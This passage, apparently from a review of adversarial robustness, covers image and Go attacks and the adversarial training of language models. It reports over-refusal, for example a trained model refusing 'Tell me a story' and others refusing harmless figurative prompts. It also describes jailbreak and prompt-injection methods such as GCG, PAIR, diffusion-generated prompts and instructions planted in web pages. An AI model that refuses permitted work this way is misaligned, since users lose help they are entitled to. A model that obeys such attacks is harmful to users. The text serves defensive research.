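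Real networks show a similar trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh reported in 2019 that when they trained networks against several kinds of perturbation at once, none was as robust to each kind as a network trained against that kind alone. On MNIST, networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together reached only about 50% accuracy, because they learned to mask their gradients.

Small rotations and shifts of an image lie outside any perturbation ball of the usual size. Moving a white stroke on a black background by one pixel changes the values along its edge by the full brightness range, far more than an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 allows. Engstrom and colleagues found in 2017 that such movements fool ordinary image classifiers, and that ℓ∞ adversarial training gives little protection. For unforeseen corruptions, which involve no attacker, Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training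 made networks more accurate on noisy and blurred images, but less accurate on images with fog or reduced contrast.

The broadest comparison is MultiRobustBench, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023. It tests 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that the models' average robustness had improved, but every one did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. This standard is severe, because one strong attack out of 180 is enough to fail a model. In Talluri's own tests of leading models across several norms, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points lower than average robustness.

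### Training against several threats

Developers can include several perturbation types in the training attack. The simplest way is to run a separate attack for each type and train on the most damaging result, or on all of them. With three norms and ten attack steps for each, one training step needs 31 forward and backward passes, compared with 11 for a single norm.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* describes a way to do this within a single attack. At every step, the attack computes the gradient once, finds the best move under each norm, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way correctly classified a little under half of the test images when the attacker could choose among ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 0.03, ℓ2 perturbations of radius 0.5 and ℓ1 perturbations of radius 12. This was better than earlier combined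 methods and not far below what the early PGD-trained networks achieved against ℓ∞ alone.

Training against several norms recovers a good deal of robustness to those norms. But the developer has to list the threats in advance, so the training will not include attacks that nobody has thought of.

### New opponents in Go

Go offers an unusually clear test of this last problem, because the best programs are far stronger than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and anyone can see who won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that an attacking program, or adversary, that loses to amateur players could win 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo fails to recognise that the group is in danger until it is too late. A human expert learned to carry out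 the same attack without a computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove the weakness. They trained each new adversary through many games against a frozen copy of the defended program. The adversary could run the program's network on any position but could not see its weights.

Tseng and colleagues studied three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, where they made up at most a few tenths of a percent of games. The researchers also ran their own, more intensive version, with nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the adversary then trained against the improved defender. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer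 to test whether the architecture caused the vulnerability.

The table shows how often new adversaries won. "Visits" is the number of positions the defender examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defended program | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
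| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, final round | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81 |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences worked against the adversaries used in training. KataGo never lost to the original adversary after its extra training, and in each of the nine rounds the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the previous attacker. But a variant of the same attack could still beat it. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but the program had apparently learned particular shapes rather than the general idea that a ring can be captured.

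In the new "gift" attack, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. So adversarial training had neither removed the known weakness nor prevented an adversary from finding another.

Attacking also took much less computation than defending. The gift adversary used 6% as much computation as its victim's training, and the separately trained ring adversary used less than 5%. The final adversary of the nine rounds used more, at 26%.

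Still, the nine rounds of adversarial training made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, even after 1,401 days of GPU time. By contrast, the original adversary quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

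In image classifiers, PGD reaches similar losses on an image wherever it starts, which may be why training against one perturbation also protects against the others. Strategies in Go are not interchangeable in this way. Adversarial training seems to generalise well when the attack samples a small region thoroughly, and poorly when the attacker can invent a different kind of attack. The Go experiments date from 2024 and involve one program and one way of learning from self-play, so other systems may do better.

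### What a certificate rules out

A sound certificate rules out every attack inside the ball around a given image, including attacks nobody has discovered. It does not cover a larger radius, a rotation, or the part of another norm's ball that lies outside the certified region. There is also no equivalent of the usual certificates for an opponent who plays a whole game.

A certified accuracy of 35.8% measured on 10,000 test images should hold to within about one percentage point for new images from the same source. If users submit a different kind of photograph, this figure no longer applies and the developer has to run the proofs again.

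A certificate does not show that an image is genuine, because an attacker who moves an image out of its certified ball may land at a point where the network certifies a wrong answer. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses certificates to find such points. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.3. No change within that radius can alter the network's answer, so the attack takes a larger step. If it finds a wrong answer at a distance of 0.9 with a certified radius of 0.2, it can move back to 0.7 without another test, because the answer cannot change on the way. Repeating this brings the altered image closer to the original.

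The attack produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. The certificates still hold, because every successful example lies outside the original ball. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret, but that would help little against an attacker with white-box access, who can compute them.

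With randomized smoothing, the developer also chooses how often a certificate may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues used a significance level of 0.005, five times the failure probability that Cohen and colleagues allowed. On 10,000 images, the higher level allows up to 50 false certificates on average instead of 10.

### Proofs and rounding

Deterministic proofs have no such failure rate, but most ignore rounding. In the single-precision arithmetic that networks commonly use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that result gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. If a network computed its margin this way, it could get 0 even though a proof had correctly shown that the margin is 1 in exact arithmetic.

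Real networks rarely contain such large numbers, but in 2020 Jia and Rinard searched systematically for images on which rounding made a verifier's robustness claim false, and they found some. A developer can guard against this by requiring a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding at every step.

Rounding also makes it hard to resolve conflicting results from different verifiers. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted a slightly relaxed version of it. Since 2026, the altered input has to satisfy the stated limits exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with one fixed version of the software. If that output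 misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its result does not count against a tool that reported a proof.

Software errors are a separate risk. Talluri cites a benchmark called SoundnessBench, which revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Partial guarantees for adversarial training

Could theory supply a guarantee for adversarial training itself, without a verifier? The best-known attempt is *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. They replaced the fixed radius with a price. The attacker may change an image by any amount but pays γ‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change and γ is a constant. Training lowers the attacker's best net result,

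φ(x) = max over δ of [ L(x + δ) − γ‖δ‖² ].

This definition immediately gives a bound. Since φ(x) is the maximum, L(x + δ) ≤ φ(x) + γ‖δ‖² for every δ. Averaging over the images, any attacker whose squared changes average at most ρ can raise the average loss to at most

average of φ + γρ.

The bound is useful only if someone can compute φ. The penalty term makes this possible if it curves downwards more than the loss curves upwards. The whole expression then has a single peak, unlike the loss that PGD climbs, and gradient ascent will find it.

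*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* places this method in a wider family, in which the attacker may shift the whole distribution of inputs by a limited amount. It also notes that earlier papers in this family tested their networks with ordinary attacks on individual images.

The conditions are hard to meet in practice. The theory needs smooth activations, which rules out ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. Even with smooth activations, a deep network can curve sharply, which forces γ to be large. If γ has to be 100 and the attacker's average squared change, ρ, is 0.25 (the square of the customary ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10), the term γρ alone is 25, while a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten labels has a loss of only 2.3. Developers can choose a smaller γ and still get a working training method, but they lose the assurance that gradient ascent has found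 the maximum.

The guarantee also bounds only the average loss. With γ = 2, ρ = 0.01 and an average φ of 0.30, the average loss under attack is at most 0.32. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so up to 46% of the answers could still be wrong. Because ρ limits the attack only on average, an attacker could leave 99% of the images alone and move the remaining 1% by a distance of 1.

Theorists have also studied whether adversarial training reaches a good solution. In 2019, Gao and colleagues proved that, for extremely wide networks, it brings the training loss under attack close to the lowest achievable robust loss, which they showed to be close to zero. Each weight in such a network has to move only slightly during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, and gradient descent on such a function is well understood.

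Practical networks are much narrower than the proof requires, and their weights move a long way during training. The result also concerns only the loss under the attack used in training, so it does not rule out a stronger attack, just as Danskin's theorem does not cover perturbations that PGD failed to find. It applies only to the training images, so robust overfitting is still possible.

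## Adversarial training of language models

A language model can fail under attack in two ways. In a jailbreak, the attacker, usually the user, gets the model to write something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, the model is working for an honest user but obeys instructions that someone has planted in a web page, email or document it reads. Developers train against both as they do for image models, by repeatedly attacking the current model and updating its weights so that it responds correctly.

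### From pixels to words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only add, delete or replace whole tokens, not shift one by 8/255 as they could a pixel value, so they can't move from one text to another in small gradient steps. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a request.

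A small perturbation ball also fails to capture "the same request". Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence changes every token but keeps the meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained to resist elaborate automated attacks may still comply when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. They also say the goal of training differs, since a classifier should keep its answer when the input changes slightly, whereas a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt.

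If a classifier's worst-case loss is below 0.69, it cannot give a wrong answer, but no loss threshold guarantees that a language model will not give a harmful reply. A language model can word such a reply in countless ways, and making one wording unlikely does not rule out the others.

Robustness is also harder to measure with certainty in language models than in classifiers. It is clear when an attack has made a classifier give a wrong answer, but someone has to judge whether a language model's reply is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that, in some cases, most of the attacks their judge counted as successful were not. A score can therefore understate a language model's robustness as well as overstate it.

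### Training on attacked prompts

The first method to work against a range of attacks was R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced together with a test set of 510 harmful behaviours. It trains against GCG, an automated search for text that makes a harmful reply more likely when added to a request. A full search took 20 minutes per request, far too long for a training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves them gradually, much as "free" training reuses leftover perturbations. Each update has three steps:

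1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five more steps of the attack on each, against the current model.
2. Compute a loss that falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
3. Add the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, so that the model stays useful, and update the weights.

Every 50 updates, the program restarts a fifth of the pool. Training a model with 7 billion weights took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics cards. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 30.2% for the next most robust model. The improvement was smaller against attacks that do not resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

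The R2D2 model also refused too many harmless requests. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave it 40 such requests, and it answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story", yet it accepted some harmful requests that began with "Could you please". It had apparently learned to refuse commands, because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands. Widely used knowledge tests missed the problem because they do not use the chat format that users see.

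### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid searching through text. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that can change continuously. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), shifts the embeddings of a harmful request in ten gradient steps, within a small ℓ2 radius, to make a given harmful reply more likely. It then holds the shifts fixed and updates the model's weights with the same three kinds of loss as R2D2. A variant, CAPO, leaves out the harmless conversations and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

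Most shifted embeddings correspond to no text, so it was not obvious that training on them would help against real prompts. On Mistral 7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. The perturbations seem to be essential. On a smaller model, training with CAPO's loss but no attack lowered GCG's success by 2.5 percentage points, and adding a single-step attack lowered it by 62.5. That experiment did not test whether a single-step attack can cause the sudden collapse familiar from image classifiers. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on simplified, linear transformers. For these it derives a bound on the harm from text attacks, and the bound falls as the embedding radius used in training grows.

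Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations, the values in the model's intermediate layers. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers at once, with a separate ℓ2 limit on the perturbation to each. They reason that these layers represent more abstract features than the input does, so training there may act on the unwanted behaviour itself. On Llama 3 8B, LAT combined with embedding perturbations cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 19.7% to 0.9% and that of PAIR attacks from 8.9% to 3.3%.

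However, much of the gain against GCG came from training on refusals, which reduced GCG's success rate to 3.9% even without perturbations. The same training raised PAIR's success rate to 14.3%, so the perturbations mattered most against PAIR.

### What the methods cost

Xhonneux and colleagues count 166 million forward and backward passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their headline figure of a 299-fold reduction in computation therefore applies to CAPO, and the reduction for CAT is about 700-fold. But their count for R2D2 assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, while the HarmBench paper describes 500 updates with eight each. Counted the same way, the shorter run would need about 10 million passes, about 44 times as many as CAT.

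Counting passes also overstates the difference in financial cost, because GPUs can process many attack candidates at once. Sheshadri and colleagues' method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

*MixAT* (2025) compares the methods' costs in dollars and proposes a new method. In half of the training batches, MixAT paraphrases the harmful request persuasively and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so the perturbation ball is centred on a prompt that is already adversarial. The table gives results for Zephyr 7B. The fourth column counts a request as broken if any of six attacks or the plain request succeeds, as AutoAttack does for images. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests (the XSTest set) the model answered.

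| Training | Cost ($) | GCG succeeds (%) | Any attack succeeds (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 192 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 20 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| LAT | 8 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Paraphrases only | 9 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 11 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 80 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

R2D2 stopped every GCG attack, but at least one other attack succeeded on three quarters of the requests. The LAT row probably understates how well the method works, because the researchers struggled to tune it and could not reproduce the better results of a published LAT model. MixAT clearly gives the best compromise, and it stays affordable for larger models, at $53 for one with 32 billion weights. But that model answered only 47.2% of the harmless requests, down from 98.8%.

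These scores are rough. The attacks used 40 harmful requests, so MixAT's 15% is six successful attacks, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 30%. Implementation affects the scores even more. PAIR broke the published R2D2 model on 60% of requests in a table by Xhonneux and colleagues, but on 7.5% in the MixAT comparison.

The attack still takes most of the computation, even in the more efficient methods. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight attack steps take about two thirds of LAT's computation. They run the attack on a slimmed-down copy of the model and update only a tiny share of the weights, which cuts the computation per step by 29.6% but also reduces robustness somewhat. They tested this on language models used as classifiers, not on chatbots.

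### One new attack

Hu and colleagues showed in February 2026 that the earlier scores were fragile. They added an attack that uses a diffusion language model to write natural-sounding prompts. Such a model can generate a prompt to fit a given reply. The figures below are percentages for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. "Any attack" covers five attacks, two of which are not shown.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion attack | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
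|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 94 | 94 | 44 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

In the 2025 comparison, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests when MixAT with GCG was applied to the same base model. The new test used different requests and a different judge, but its four older attacks each succeeded at most 4% of the time, so the jump to 77% is due to the new attack.

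Hu and colleagues propose distributional adversarial training (DAT), which trains on prompts from the diffusion model and perturbs their embeddings as CAT does. This resembles training on generated images for CIFAR-10, and more generated data helps here too. Going from one generated prompt per harmful behaviour to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Both parts of the method are necessary. When the model was trained on the prompts without perturbing them, an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time.

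But DAT's training prompts come from the same generator as the attack it resists so well. Against GCG and PAIR, it did slightly worse than MixAT. Its 36% is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a new attack.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

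### Robustness and refusal

A low attack success rate means little unless the model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything is also safe from jailbreaks. WARDEN, the method introduced in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to the prompts on which the model does worst. Each prompt's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates training on the hardest cases. With τ = 1 and three prompts with losses of 1, 1 and 3, the prompt with the highest loss gets 79% of the weight, compared with 33% under equal weighting.

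Adding WARDEN to CAPO on Mistral 7B cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. On Zephyr 7B, the same combination cut attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The paper acknowledges that putting more weight on hard examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

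Models that refuse more are not reliably safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Because this result compares different models, it does not contradict the trade-off that appears when researchers train a single model harder.

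The harmless requests that adversarially trained models refuse often share recognisable features. *CHASE* (2026) trains a model against an attacker that is itself trained by reinforcement learning, and reports broader protection than training on fixed attack templates gives. The model answered most factual questions but refused over 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language or were framed as games or stories, presumably because the attacker had often used such framings.

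### Use in deployed systems

A model that encounters a prompt injection should continue with the user's task rather than refuse it. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains planted instructions, the model should ignore those instructions and write the summary. A sentence that would be a legitimate instruction from the user may be an attack when it appears on the page, so the model has to learn whose instructions to follow.

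*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google researchers automatically generated planted instructions and fine-tuned Gemini to keep to the user's task despite them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar approach for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, and ITPro quotes the company as saying it trains new agents "against our best automated attacker", with priority for attacks that currently work. According to TechInformed, OpenAI shipped an adversarially trained model in December 2025 after its attacker found a new class of injections.

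OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It combines this training with other safeguards and expects to keep repeating the training.

Developers have also begun to measure how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reports how often planted instructions succeed within one, ten and a hundred attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 63%.

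Outside tests of newer models suggest the same thing. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Most attacks failed, and those that disguised the request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapt after each failure. The newer version was not always more robust. Such tests measure the effect of a model's safety training as a whole, so they can't show how much adversarial training contributed.

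### Certificates for text

The verifiers that work on small image classifiers don't scale to large language models. The largest classifiers in the verification competition have about 32 million weights, and Llama 3 8B has 250 times as many. Existing certificates for text instead treat the model as a black box.

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a guarantee to a safety filter, a program that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. In its simplest form, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then repeatedly erases the last token and runs the filter again, until it has erased d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

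Suppose the filter flags a harmful request on its own. If an attacker appends at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter still flags it. The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests.

With d = 20, this takes 21 runs of the filter, which is practical. But if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the method has to check the prompt with every possible combination of tokens erased. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions, that means 166,751 versions. False alarms also increase, because each additional version is one more that the filter might flag. "Tell me how to kill a Linux process" is harmless, but it looks much more harmful without its last two words.

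The guarantee covers only requests that the filter already recognises, with at most d tokens added. It does not cover paraphrases, translations or longer additions. It offers little protection against prompt injection, since the attacker may write the whole page.

Robey and colleagues proposed SmoothLLM, an adaptation of randomized smoothing, in 2023. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority. If the random changes disable an attack in 80% of copies, a majority of nine copies resists it 98% of the time, but every reply takes nine times the computation.

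For images, the guarantee follows from the measured votes and holds for every attack within the certified radius. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack stops working once a few of its characters change. This assumption is plausible for the odd strings that GCG produces, but a persuasive paraphrase can still work after a few characters change.
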